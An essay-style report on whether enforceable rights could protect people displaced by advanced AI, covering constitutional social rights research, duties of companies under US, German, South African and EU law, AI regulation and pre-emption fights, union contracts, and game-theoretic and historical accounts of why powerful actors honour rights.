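Minkler and Prakash (2015), in *The Role of Constitutions on Poverty*, used the same reading of constitutions and found that enforceable rights reduce poverty. To separate cause from effect, they relied on whether each country's legal tradition came from England, France or elsewhere. Chilton and Versteeg object that legal traditions also affect how governments treat people in many other ways, so this method cannot isolate the effect of a constitutional clause. The objection is strong enough that the poverty finding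 deserves little weight.

Rosevear, unlike Chilton and Versteeg, found fairly strong evidence that a right to health raises public spending on health. He found no reliable link between a right to social security and income inequality. Ratifying the ICESCR was associated with falling infant mortality, which he had not expected. But his study covers only sixteen years, and countries seldom change their constitutions, so his results probably depend mostly on differences between countries that existed before the study period. He also describes Kavanagh's study of 144 countries from 1970 to 2010, in which a right to health was followed by a small but statistically significant fall in deaths among young children.

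Bjørnskov and Mchangama avoid that problem by following the same countries over fifty years, but they face another because countries often write new constitutions after a revolution, a coup or an economic collapse. Russia, for example, adopted a constitution full of social rights in 1993, when prices were rising several-fold a year. The upheaval could have caused both the new rights and the inflation. In openDemocracy's *Legalizing economic and social rights won’t help the poor*, Mchangama argues instead that new rights make governments move scarce money from poorer people to people who are good at claiming it. Landau's findings in Colombia give this some support, but the cross-country data cannot show that it happened elsewhere.

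The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A right could raise health spending without making anyone healthier, or improve health by changing how the government spends the same money. The studies also disagree about which clauses are enforceable, and none can fully separate the effect of a right from the circumstances in which a country adopted it. The average effect of the wording alone is probably small, but the effect could still be large in a few countries where people can go to court and win a specific order.

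None of these studies directly measured whether unemployed adults received an income. They cover a period when nearly every government needed most of its people to work, so they may overstate what the same clauses would achieve if that need disappeared.

### Rights that come with an organisation

Some constitutional rights do seem to work. In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016), Chilton and Versteeg found that governments showed more respect for the rights to form unions and political parties when the constitution protected those rights. Constitutional protection of free expression or freedom of movement appeared to make no difference. Their book *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020) extends the argument to religious groups and supports it with case studies from countries including Poland, Russia and Tunisia.

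They explain this by the difficulty of resisting. A person whose right to speak has been violated has to find others in the same position and persuade them to take a risk together. A union already has members, money and a way to contact everyone, and its leaders have a reason to resist because they could lose their positions if the government closed it down. Even so, organisations mostly slow a determined government rather than stop it.

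Rights to income, housing and health belong to individuals, so on this theory they are among the weaker rights. Schools and hospitals are organisations, but Chilton and Versteeg doubt that they would fight for wider access, since poor patients may cost a hospital money and many schools depend on government funding. Lawsuits can also weaken collective action, because someone who can win her own treatment in court has less reason to join a campaign. Hirschl and Rosevear (2011), in *Constitutional law meets comparative politics*, similarly find that strong protection by courts is not associated with generous welfare, and they point to influences outside the courtroom, including unions and left-wing parties.

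This is bad news for people without workplaces, though not entirely. Unions would lose members as jobs disappeared, but parties and churches do not depend on anyone having a job and might gain members who had more free time. However, the statistical finding is about organisations defending their own right to exist. It does not show that they could win an income for their members, which would cost a government much more than leaving the organisations alone.

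People without jobs have organised successfully before. Most members of the Treatment Action Campaign were unemployed, and many met through clinics and support groups. The campaign also had paid staff, foreign donors and trade union allies, which a movement of redundant workers might find harder to get if unions were shrinking.

In the United States, the National Welfare Rights Organization had more than 20,000 paying members at its peak in the late 1960s, most of them mothers on welfare. Its organisers recruited people in and around welfare offices by helping them claim special payments for things like furniture and winter clothes. When states replaced those payments with flat grants, members had less reason to stay, and the organisation went bankrupt in 1975. An online-only system like South Africa's also removes the waiting rooms where claimants could meet. They can still find each other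 on social media, where #PayTheGrants has a page, but many lack the phone and internet access this requires.

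## Can such rights be enforced against the companies that control advanced AI?

In most of the cases on income, housing and health, judges gave orders to governments. But a company that controls advanced AI could affect a redundant person as much as a ministry does, for example by running the software that decides whether she can rent a flat or open a bank account. Marciniak calls this private governance in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026). He thinks the risk to people's rights is greatest when they need a service, cannot easily get it elsewhere, cannot see how the company makes decisions and have no effective way to challenge them. Whether they could enforce their constitutional rights against the company depends heavily on where they live.

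### Why constitutions mostly bind governments

The Fourteenth Amendment to the United States Constitution guarantees due process and equal protection in a sentence that begins "No State shall". In the *Civil Rights Cases* (1883), the Supreme Court relied on that wording to strike down a federal law against racial discrimination by inns, theatres and railways, because their owners were private. Under this state action doctrine, most American constitutional rights protect people only against the government.

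The doctrine can leave someone who depends on a company with very little protection. In 1971, Metropolitan Edison, a private utility in Pennsylvania, cut off Catherine Jackson's electricity over unpaid bills. She argued that she should have had notice and a hearing first, as New York's welfare claimants had won in *Goldberg v. Kelly* in 1970. The Supreme Court rejected her claim by six votes to three in 1974 because the utility was not part of the state, even though the state regulated it heavily and it had little or no competition.

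The exceptions are narrow. In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the court held that a shipbuilding company that owned a whole town could not stop a Jehovah's Witness from handing out leaflets on its pavements. A company generally counts as the state only if it does something that governments have traditionally and exclusively done, and in 2019 the court said that very few activities qualify. A federal appeals court decided in 2020 that running YouTube did not qualify. A company that used AI to run a town's police force might, but one that used it to screen most of the country's job applicants almost certainly would not.

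The doctrine has the reasonable purpose of protecting the freedom of private parties. A newspaper editor with a constitutional duty to be impartial, for example, could not choose what to print. Legislators can also bind companies by statute, as Congress did when it banned discrimination by hotels and larger employers in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. But an ordinary majority can repeal a statute, and no court can order Congress to pass one. The doctrine also works better when customers can leave a company that treats them badly, and Jackson could not leave.

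### South Africa, Germany and the duty to protect

South Africa's constitution goes further than most in applying rights to private people and companies. Under section 8, a right binds them "if, and to the extent that, it is applicable", which judges decide by looking at the right and the duty it would create. In 2011, the Constitutional Court applied this to a religious trust that wanted to remove a state primary school, Juma Musjid, from its land. The trust did not have to pay for the children's teaching, but the judges held that it must not improperly interfere with their education, so it had to wait while the province looked for other schools.

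Later that year, the same court let a property company, Blue Moonlight, evict 86 people from a building in Johannesburg, but delayed the eviction so that the city could find them temporary accommodation. The judges said that an owner might have to be patient but could not be expected to house people for free indefinitely. By the same reasoning, a South African court might stop an AI company from blocking someone's access to her benefits, but would be unlikely to make the company pay those benefits itself.

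German courts apply constitutional rights to companies less directly. In 1950, Erich Lüth, a Hamburg official, called for a boycott of a film by Veit Harlan, who had directed the Nazi propaganda film *Jud Süß*. The film's producer and distributor won a court order against Lüth under the civil code. The Federal Constitutional Court overturned it in 1958, holding that basic rights also express values that judges must respect when they interpret private law. Under this approach, which lawyers call indirect horizontal effect, a person sues or defends herself under ordinary law and uses the constitution to argue how that law should be interpreted.

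In 2018, the court considered how this applies to powerful private organisations. A football club had banned a 16-year-old Bayern Munich fan from stadiums across Germany for about two years after trouble between supporters, although prosecutors dropped the case against him. The judges held that an organiser that opens an event to the general public needs a factual reason to exclude someone if the ban would seriously affect that person's part in social life. The organiser must also generally hear the person's side and explain its decision if asked. The fan still lost, because the club had reasonable grounds to expect more trouble. The judges said that the power to exclude people in this way can come from a monopoly or from structural superiority, and a dominant AI company could have either.

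Germany's highest civil court reached a similar result against Facebook in 2021. It held that the company's terms on blocking accounts were invalid because they did not guarantee users advance notice, reasons and a chance to reply. These are close to the protections Jackson failed to get from her electricity company.

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. As Marciniak notes, it does not give people a direct claim against every business decision. But the Court of Justice of the European Union has let workers rely on some of its articles against private employers, as it did in 2018 for the right to paid annual leave. In 2014, it had refused to do the same for workers' right to information and consultation, because that article leaves the details to other laws. This vague drafting could hurt employees whose employer plans to replace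 them with AI, because they would need the right to be consulted.

Another option is to sue the state for failing to protect people from a company. A Romanian company dismissed an engineer, Bogdan Bărbulescu, in 2007 after monitoring personal messages he had sent from work. In 2017, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Romania had violated his right to private life because its courts had not properly checked whether the company had warned him about the monitoring or had a good reason to read the messages. The court awarded him legal costs but no compensation. The ruling has made European courts examine workplace monitoring more carefully, but it did not require his former employer to do anything.

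American constitutional law generally does not require the government to protect people from harm by private parties. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a county had not violated a four-year-old boy's rights by failing to protect him from his father's violence, even though its social workers knew he was in danger.

### What the rules for companies can compel

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. Under them, companies should carry out due diligence by looking for, preventing and helping to repair harm that their business does to people's rights. Michael Santoro and Brewer Stone apply this to AI in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *AI at Work Is a Global Governance Stress Test*. For example, an employer would test its hiring software for bias and let people appeal to a human against important decisions. Nobody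 can sue a company for breaking the principles, although they have influenced several laws. A company could also follow them and still replace its whole staff with AI, since dismissing people to save money does not in itself violate human rights.

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 made some of this compulsory, but in February 2026 the EU published amendments that narrowed it before any company had to comply. Eubelius' *Omnibus I package*, a law firm's summary, reports that the directive now covers EU companies with 5,000 employees and revenue of €1.5 billion, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million. For companies based elsewhere, the only test is €1.5 billion of revenue within the EU. All of these companies have until July 2029 to comply.

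Because of the employee threshold, a European company could become exempt from the directive by automating. Suppose a retailer with revenue of €10 billion uses software to cut its workforce from 8,000 to 4,000. It would eventually fall outside the directive, even if its revenue stayed the same. An American AI developer could not become exempt this way, because no employee threshold applies to foreign companies.

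National authorities will be able to order companies to act and fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide revenue, according to the European Commission. The original directive required countries to set the maximum fine at 5 per cent or more. The EU also removed its common rules on when victims can claim damages, leaving this to national law, and no longer requires countries to let unions and campaign groups sue on victims' behalf. According to the preamble to the amendments, published on EUR-Lex, a company can comply fully and still fail to discover some of the harm it does.

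The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre calls this a "massive rollback" but still considers the directive a landmark. That is fair, because most EU countries previously had no general law of this kind. France has had one since 2017. A postal workers' union used it to sue La Poste, and in 2023 a Paris court ordered the company to improve its written plan for preventing harm. But the court refused to order the specific measures the union wanted.

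The directive would do very little for people who have already lost their jobs. The rights it protects include fair pay and safe conditions at work, but not an income for people without work. It also does not require AI developers to investigate how customers use their products, including whether those customers dismiss staff as a result.

The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database. Only the EU had ratified it. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, the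 treaty needs five ratifications to come into force, including three from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the remaining four must come from members.

Governments that join the Council of Europe's AI treaty must apply its obligations to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each government can choose between applying the same obligations and taking "other appropriate measures" (Council of Europe, 2024), and can change its choice at any time. Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second, while the EU will apply the obligations through its AI Act. The Council of Europe's own parliamentary assembly regretted that the treaty does not cover companies and public authorities equally, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

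The treaty does not cover national defence, and governments do not have to apply it to AI that protects national security. It would therefore do little to restrain a government whose power depended on automated weapons. An individual also could not use the treaty to sue an AI company unless her country passed a law giving her a claim.

Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, argue that even the EU's AI laws use the language of rights to justify what is really risk management. Dutch and Austrian courts have enforced the GDPR for particular people, so this claim goes too far if it means that the rights have no practical effect. But it does fit much of the AI Act, which mostly requires companies to test and document their systems and relies on regulators to check that they do. A redundant worker with a complaint would usually have to persuade a regulator to take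 it up.

### Promises a company can withdraw

Companies also make voluntary promises. On 9 November 2026, ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

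A more specific promise can be just as easy to withdraw. In 2023, Anthropic published a policy committing it to pause development of more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause on its own, arguing that this would achieve little if its competitors carried on. The Center for AI Safety later organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", citing this decision as one reason, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

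Anthropic may have been right about its competitors, but it could act on that judgment only because nobody else had a legal right to enforce the pause. Its policy had always allowed its board to approve changes. If a statute had required the pause, Anthropic would have had to persuade legislators to repeal it, and a regulator or court could have enforced it until they did. A statute could also have bound competitors in the same country, which would have weakened Anthropic's main argument for withdrawing.

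California has made AI companies' safety promises a little easier to enforce. Since January 2026, a state law has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But a developer can change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If an AI company pledged part of its profits to displaced workers, a signed contract or money already in an independent trust would protect those workers better than a policy the company could change.

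### How companies and governments limit these duties

Companies can challenge a law in court, and the lawsuit can work even if no judge rules on it. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and the US Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the state replaced it with a weaker law before any court decided the cases.

Companies can also pay to change the law. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and other app companies spent about $200 million on a California ballot measure to keep their drivers from counting as employees, and won with nearly 59 per cent of the vote. Governments sometimes lobby for their companies too. In a joint trade statement with the United States in August 2025, the EU agreed to try to ensure that its due diligence directive did not unduly restrict transatlantic trade. The EU narrowed the directive a few months later, although European businesses had also pressed for this.

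Santoro and Stone warn that companies can also escape regulation by moving work that relies on AI to places with the weakest rules. But a company that wants European customers must follow European law in its dealings with them, wherever it keeps its servers. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, use Meta as an example. Europe provides about a quarter of its revenue, and European regulators have fined it over €2.5 billion under the GDPR. They argue that Meta changed how it handles data because ignoring the rules was expensive, not because its executives admired European values. This leverage depends on Europeans having money to spend, so Meta would have less to lose by leaving if most of them lost their wages.

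In the United States, federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. Most American laws on AI come from the states, so a single federal law could pre-empt many of them. A 2025 proposal would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted it down 99 to 1, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

President Trump then tried to limit state laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes his executive order of 11 December 2025, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would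 override state laws like Colorado's if the two conflicted.

Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that an executive order alone cannot do so. Only the Constitution, an act of Congress or an agency using powers Congress gave it can pre-empt state law, and courts settle any dispute. But a state may decide not to pass a law if it expects an expensive lawsuit and a loss of funding.

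Congress could pre-empt state laws much more securely. In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered it the best federal plan so far for the safety of the most advanced AI, but thought its broad pre-emption would make it harmful overall. Sacha Haworth, head of the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, complained in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Unlike a federal floor, a ceiling would stop states from adding stronger protections.

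Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would stop states from creating new duties for AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents, but only for catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). In November, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. As of early December, Congress has passed no law that generally pre-empts state AI laws. Democrats take control of the House in January, which makes it less likely that Congress will bar states from setting stricter rules.

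The FRONTIER Act would not stop states from regulating organisations that use AI rather than develop it, so a state could still make employers give notice before replacing people with software. A broader law, like the one proposed in 2025, might have prevented that.

### What a company can owe, and what only a state can provide

Laws already impose several duties on companies towards the people they hire, dismiss or make decisions about.

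| Duty | Existing example | What the worker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Fair decisions | Article 22 of the GDPR | Human review of certain decisions made by software |
| Notice | US WARN Act of 1988 | 60 days' warning of many large layoffs, or up to 60 days' pay if the employer gives none |
| Consultation | EU directive on collective redundancies | Talks between the employer and workers' representatives before it dismisses a large group |
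| Compensation | Social plans in Germany | Usually a lump sum, which an elected works council can often secure through arbitration |

These duties give people time to prepare, and sometimes a payment, but none of them normally prevents a company from replacing its workers. For example, a German works council can often win compensation for redundancies but cannot veto them.

Santoro and Stone would add a labour-rights impact assessment, which an employer would carry out before using an AI system to hire, schedule or dismiss people, again after six months, and every year after that. If the employer had no proper assessment, a court would presume that a disputed dismissal was unlawful unless the employer proved otherwise. Under New York City's hiring law, by contrast, a missing audit did not prove that an employer had broken the law.

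They also argue that most of the law needed to govern AI at work already exists. That is plausible for people with an employer. For people without one, Santoro and Stone propose a guaranteed minimum of income and health care, which a government would have to pay for.

A guaranteed income has to continue whatever happens to a particular company. Anna's freight company could give her three months' severance pay, but it might go bankrupt long before she reached retirement age. A young person who has never had a job has no former employer to pay them. When the carmaker Studebaker closed its main American factory in 1963, its pension fund could not cover everything it had promised, and about 4,000 workers under 60 received roughly 15 per cent of the value of the pensions they had earned. Congress created a public insurer for private pensions eleven years later.

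A company can contribute to such an income mainly by paying tax, which it owes to the state and not to Anna. She could sue the state for her payment, but not an AI company for avoiding the tax meant to fund it. Governments also find it hard to tax multinationals. Over 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15 per cent for the largest ones, to reduce what they gain by shifting profits to tax havens. In January 2026, after the United States threatened retaliatory taxes, the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from two of the main rules. Other governments can still tax what those groups earn locally, but they have less power to tax profits recorded elsewhere. Many of the most valuable AI companies are American, so the exemption could greatly reduce what other countries can collect for their redundant workers.

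### Would a union contract work better?

Some of the strictest limits on how companies use AI are in contracts that unions have negotiated. The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Under the contract it won, material produced by AI does not count as literary or source material, so a studio cannot use an AI draft to reduce a writer's credit or pay. Studios also cannot require writers to use AI, and must tell them if AI produced any of the material they are given.

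A contract like this has advantages over an individual right. Its terms are more exact than a general law could be, because people who know the industry wrote them. Writers are well placed to notice a breach, and the union can take it to arbitration, so no single writer has to risk her career. A studio that ignored the terms could also face another strike when the contract ended. This is consistent with Chilton and Versteeg's finding that constitutional rights work better when an organisation has its own reasons to defend them.

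But the contract covered only people who wrote for the studios that signed it. It set minimum numbers of writers for many television series but could not stop a studio from making fewer series. It also lasted only three years, so the writers had to bargain again in 2026. Most workers have no union to bargain for them. Only about 6 per cent of private-sector employees in the United States belong to one.

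Freelancers are in an even weaker position. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, cites a study which found that freelancers in the most exposed occupations lost both work and earnings after ChatGPT and image generators came out, and that a record of good work did not protect them. American freelancers can also break competition law by agreeing on minimum prices, so self-employed translators might not be able to copy the screenwriters even if they were well organised.

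Dockworkers went further than the screenwriters and won an income for people whom machines had replaced. Marc Levinson describes in *The Box* (2006) how shipping containers removed most of the manual work of loading and unloading ships. In 1960, the union on the American West Coast accepted new machinery in return for a fund of about $5 million a year, which paid for early retirement and protected regular workers' earnings. In New York, employers later guaranteed eligible dockworkers pay for 1,600 hours a year, whether or not there was work for them.

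The employers agreed to this because a strike could close the ports and because they expected containers to save them a great deal of money. In effect, the dockworkers exchanged their consent to automation for guarantees while the employers still needed that consent. The guarantees covered men already established on the docks, but not the younger people whom the ports would otherwise have hired.

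Workers who can still disrupt an AI company or its customers could try to negotiate something similar. They would do well to ask for the money in advance, in a trust the employer does not control, because they may not be able to strike for it later. People whom machines have already replaced cannot strike, so they would need support from workers who still can or from a government that answers to them.

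## What would make powerful actors respect the rights of people they do not need?

When a court rules for people with no bargaining power, it relies on others to carry out the ruling. If a few people controlled the AI systems that ran the police, the benefits office and most of the economy, it would be up to them to enforce rulings against themselves. Political scientists have for decades studied a similar problem with kings and dictators, who also command the people who ought to restrain them.

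### How a written right helps people resist together

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) explains why a ruler might obey a constitution that nobody above him can enforce. His model has a ruler and two groups of citizens, who can remove the ruler only if both groups resist. The ruler therefore does best by violating one group's rights and leaving the other alone.

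Suppose farmers and townspeople each earn 8 units a year, and the ruler tries to seize 3 units from the farmers. Resisting costs a group 1 unit. These numbers are invented, but they show the problem:

| | Townspeople resist | Townspeople stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers resist | Farmers 7, townspeople 7; the ruler falls | Farmers 4, townspeople 8 |
| Farmers give in | Farmers 5, townspeople 7 | Farmers 5, townspeople 8 |

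The townspeople end the year with more if they stay out, whatever the farmers do. The farmers can see this, so they give in, and the ruler keeps the 3 units.

The townspeople may decide differently if they think about later years. A ruler who got away with this might seize 3 units every year from one group or the other, chosen at random, which would cost each group 1.5 units a year on average. If helping the farmers once would deter the ruler for good, the townspeople would pay 1 unit now to save 1.5 units in every later year. Let *d* be what a unit next year is worth to them today. Helping pays if

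1 < 1.5 × *d* ÷ (1 − *d*), which means *d* > 0.4

Most people value next year's income at far more than 40 per cent of this year's, so the two groups have good reason to defend each other. But each must also expect the other to join in, since a group that resists alone loses a unit and gains nothing. And they have to agree on what counts as a violation. The farmers might see a new tax as theft while the townspeople think it is overdue.

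A written right can settle that disagreement in advance. If the constitution forbids taxes that parliament has not approved, both groups can see when the ruler has broken the rule, and each knows that the other can see it too. The text cannot enforce itself, but it gives both groups the same signal to act.

Weingast applies the model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. Charles II had suppressed one party, the Whigs, with help from their rivals, the Tories. His brother James II then turned on the Tories as well, and members of both parties helped to replace him. Parliament's 1689 Declaration of Rights listed things no monarch could do, such as raise taxes without Parliament's consent.

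Laboratory experiments give the model some support. The economists Cason and Mui had participants play a game in which a leader could take from others, and the others could stop it only by resisting together. When the others could not communicate, the leader left everyone alone 7 per cent of the time. When they could discuss their plans first, this rose to between 25 and 37 per cent, even though nobody had to keep their word. Even then, leaders took from someone in most games.

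González de Lara, Greif and Jha (2008) object in *The Administrative Foundations of Self-Enforcing Constitutions* that constitutional rules, too, have often had no effect on whether officials respect rights. Weingast partly accepts this in a later paper with Hadfield. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast 2014) argues that countries cannot create the rule of law just by copying the institutions of countries that have it. The rule of law also depends on ordinary people punishing violations, for example by refusing to cooperate with the violator, and expecting others to do the same.

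Economic redundancy undermines this arrangement because a group that is no longer needed may have no cooperation to withdraw. Suppose machines replace the farmers in the fields and in the army, so their resistance no longer matters. If the townspeople can still defeat the ruler alone, they do not need the farmers' help and have no selfish reason to give up a unit to defend them. If the townspeople cannot defeat him alone, nobody can stop him. The ruler could also give the townspeople 1 of the 3 units he takes from the farmers, so that they profit from the violation.

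In *The Political Impediments to Economic Reform* (1994), Weingast sorts citizens by how much a regime needs them. A regime cannot survive without its core supporters. It usually also needs some marginal supporters, who can bargain hard because the regime would fall if they left. It can safely ignore the interests of supporters it does not need, and it tends to tax its opponents rather than help them. AI could move many voters and workers from the marginal group to the group that a regime can ignore, even if none of them changed their opinions.

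People who still have leverage would have a selfish reason to help those without it if they expected to lose their own. An accountant who thinks software will replace her in five years has a reason to care how the government treats the translators it has already replaced. That reason weakens once the remaining workers feel safe, or once too few remain to influence the government.

### When does a ruler gain by breaking a right?

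A promise is a credible commitment if breaking it would cost the promiser more than keeping it. For a ruler who cares only about his own interests, this gives a simple condition. He keeps a right if

chance of successful resistance × what he would lose > what he would gain by breaking it

Suppose a powerful actor would gain 10 units by breaking a right and lose 100 by falling from power. To deter him, the chance of successful resistance must exceed 10 per cent. AI could change each of these numbers.

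| Situation | Chance of successful resistance | Expected loss | Gain from breaking the right | What the ruler does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People still work and serve in the army | 30% | 30 | 10 | Keeps it |
| Machines do most work and policing | 2% | 2 | 10 | Breaks it |
| The same, but the right has become cheap to honour | 2% | 2 | 1 | Keeps it |
| The same, but resistance is nearly hopeless | 0.5% | 0.5 | 1 | Breaks it |

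Automated policing makes protests less likely to succeed by making organisers easier to find and replacing officers who might refuse to fire. Automated production weakens strikes. If workers produce 60 of a country's 100 units of yearly income, a month-long general strike costs 5 units, but if they produce only 3, it costs a quarter of a unit, which a ruler might not notice.

Abundance could help protect a right to basic support, because support would take a smaller share of a richer economy's income and a ruler would gain less by refusing to pay for it. A chance of resistance far too small to protect the right today might then be enough. But rulers may also break rights to silence critics or to take land and electricity for data centres, and greater wealth would not necessarily weaken those motives.

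The condition also ignores the ruler's need for others to carry out his orders. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, model the soldiers and officials he depends on. If the ruler later loses power, a new government may prosecute them, as Greece did within two years of the end of its dictatorship in 1974. Argentina and Chile convicted hundreds of former officials, some more than twenty years after military rule ended.

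An official's risk of punishment for obeying an illegal order depends on what the other officials do. Suppose an officer who obeys would get ten years in prison if convicted, and a new government would convict half of those responsible. If nearly all her colleagues obey, the ruler might have a 5 per cent chance of losing power, and her expected sentence for obeying is 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 years, or three months. If most of them stall, his chance of losing power might be 60 per cent and her expected sentence three years, so she wants to do what she thinks they will do. A well-known law against torture helps each official to expect the others to hold back. The ruler may then prefer a legal policy that his officials carry out properly to an illegal one that they don't.

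Software can't be imprisoned, so replacing the officers with it would remove this restraint. The few people who gave the software its orders could still be prosecuted, and it would be easier to establish who was responsible because fewer people would be involved. But a ruler can also afford to pay a few people extremely well.

Rulers may also fail to act on the threat they face. *Do Rights to Resistance Discipline the Elites?* (Chatziathanasiou, Hippel and Kurschilgen, 2020) reports an experiment in which a random ranking decided which players earned more. Lower-ranked players could overturn the ranking if enough of them disobeyed it, and in some groups higher-ranked players could share their earnings to prevent this. On average, the threat of overthrow did not make higher-ranked players share more, so they lost their rank and a good deal of money.

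Some groups did become stable, after an overthrow happened to put more generous players at the top. These players had been generous before they gained their high rank, and everyone in their groups earned more than in the unstable groups. This fits poorly with the theory that elites extended the vote because they feared revolt, since that theory assumes elites respond sensibly to threats. It also suggests that who controls advanced AI could matter as much as what those people have to fear. But the participants played for modest sums, and a real ruler who might lose his life would probably be more attentive to threats.

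### How the Cherokee won in court and lost their land

In the 1791 Treaty of Holston, the United States guaranteed the Cherokee the lands they had not given up. By the late 1820s, the Cherokee had a written constitution, a newspaper and experienced lawyers. But white settlers had little need for their labour and wanted their land, especially after prospectors found gold on it. Georgia declared that its laws applied in Cherokee territory, and Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830 to help the president move Native nations west of the Mississippi.

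Georgia also required white people living in Cherokee territory to get a state licence. Samuel Worcester, a missionary who supported the Cherokee, refused, and a Georgia court sentenced him to four years' hard labour. In March 1832, the Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that the state's laws had no force in Cherokee territory.

Georgia had not sent a lawyer to argue its case, and its courts ignored the order to release Worcester. The Supreme Court had finished its term and could do nothing more until the following year. President Andrew Jackson, who supported removal, wrote that the decision had "fell still born". He probably never said the more famous line daring the chief justice to enforce it. The court had not ordered him to do anything, and he had no wish to make Georgia comply.

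Georgia's governor released Worcester and a fellow missionary in January 1833, under a settlement that gave the Cherokee nothing. In late 1832, South Carolina was defying the federal government over tariffs, and Jackson's allies did not want Georgia to join it, so they pressed both sides to settle. The missionaries had influential supporters in the churches, and the state lost nothing by freeing them.

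In 1835, a small group of Cherokee without authority from their government signed a treaty giving up the nation's land in the East. Over 15,000 people signed petitions against it, but the Senate ratified it with one vote to spare. In 1838, soldiers forced about 16,000 Cherokee from their homes. The usual estimate is that about 4,000 died in the camps and on the journey west.

The Cherokee had most of what a good drafter can provide. Their treaties identified who held the right, who owed it and which land it covered, and they won a judgment from the highest court in the country. But they had no enforcer with the means to act, and their opponent had no reason to obey. About 300,000 white people lived in Georgia alone, so armed resistance was close to hopeless. In 1832, Georgia began giving Cherokee land to white settlers by lottery, so thousands of voters had a personal stake in the violation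 of Cherokee rights. Georgia was acting like Weingast's ruler, who shares the farmers' 3 units with the townspeople.

Courts partly revived the removed nations' treaty rights much later. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Supreme Court considered promises the United States had made to the Creek Nation, which it had also forced west. The Court ruled five to four that Congress had never abolished the Creek reservation, so Oklahoma could not prosecute Native Americans for serious crimes there. In 2021, the state's courts applied the same reasoning to the Cherokee reservation. Oklahoma objected loudly to these rulings but complied with them.

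The McGirt ruling returned no land, and most residents of eastern Oklahoma noticed little difference. In 2022 the court narrowed it by letting the state prosecute non-Native people who commit crimes against Native Americans on reservations. The Creek and Cherokee nations were also not powerless by the 2020s, since they had governments, businesses, lawyers and voters. Written promises can outlast the people who break them and become useful once officials obey courts again. But McGirt came 188 years after Worcester, and a person who has lost her income needs a right she can enforce in her own lifetime.

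Some weak groups fare better. In 2012 Germany's constitutional court ruled in favor of asylum seekers, who could not vote, and officials obeyed. German voters and companies rely on that court for their own protection, so defying it would have alarmed many of them. Georgia's leaders did not have this worry, because the settlers who might have objected expected to receive the land.

### Arendt on people without a community

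Hannah Arendt, a German Jewish philosopher, fled the Nazis in 1933 and was stateless for over a decade. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), she asked why human rights had done so little for the millions of Europeans who lost their citizenship between the world wars. Once these people had no government of their own, no authority would protect the rights that philosophers had said everyone held simply by being human. Other countries treated the stateless mainly as a nuisance.

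Arendt thought that someone had fallen outside the law if committing a crime would improve their position. The police could detain a stateless person indefinitely without charge, but a stateless person accused of theft got a lawyer and a trial. Arendt concluded that people need a more basic right, "the right to have rights", meaning the right to belong to a community that will uphold their other rights.

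She also compared stateless people with slaves. She thought even slaves belonged to some kind of human community, because others "needed, used, and exploited" their labour. This minimal belonging did not stop slaveholders from torturing them. But her account is especially relevant to people whose labour nobody needs, because she thought being unnecessary could leave someone with even less protection than being exploited.

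Arendt's conclusion is too strong for the present day. European courts now protect many people who are not citizens, although only because states obey their rulings. Most people who lose their work to AI would also keep their citizenship and their votes, which the people she described had lost. Her argument does suggest that they should be most unwilling to let a government make either conditional on having a job or paying tax. A government that wanted to stop supporting them could begin by restricting who counted as a member of the political community, as England did when it took the vote from men on poor relief.

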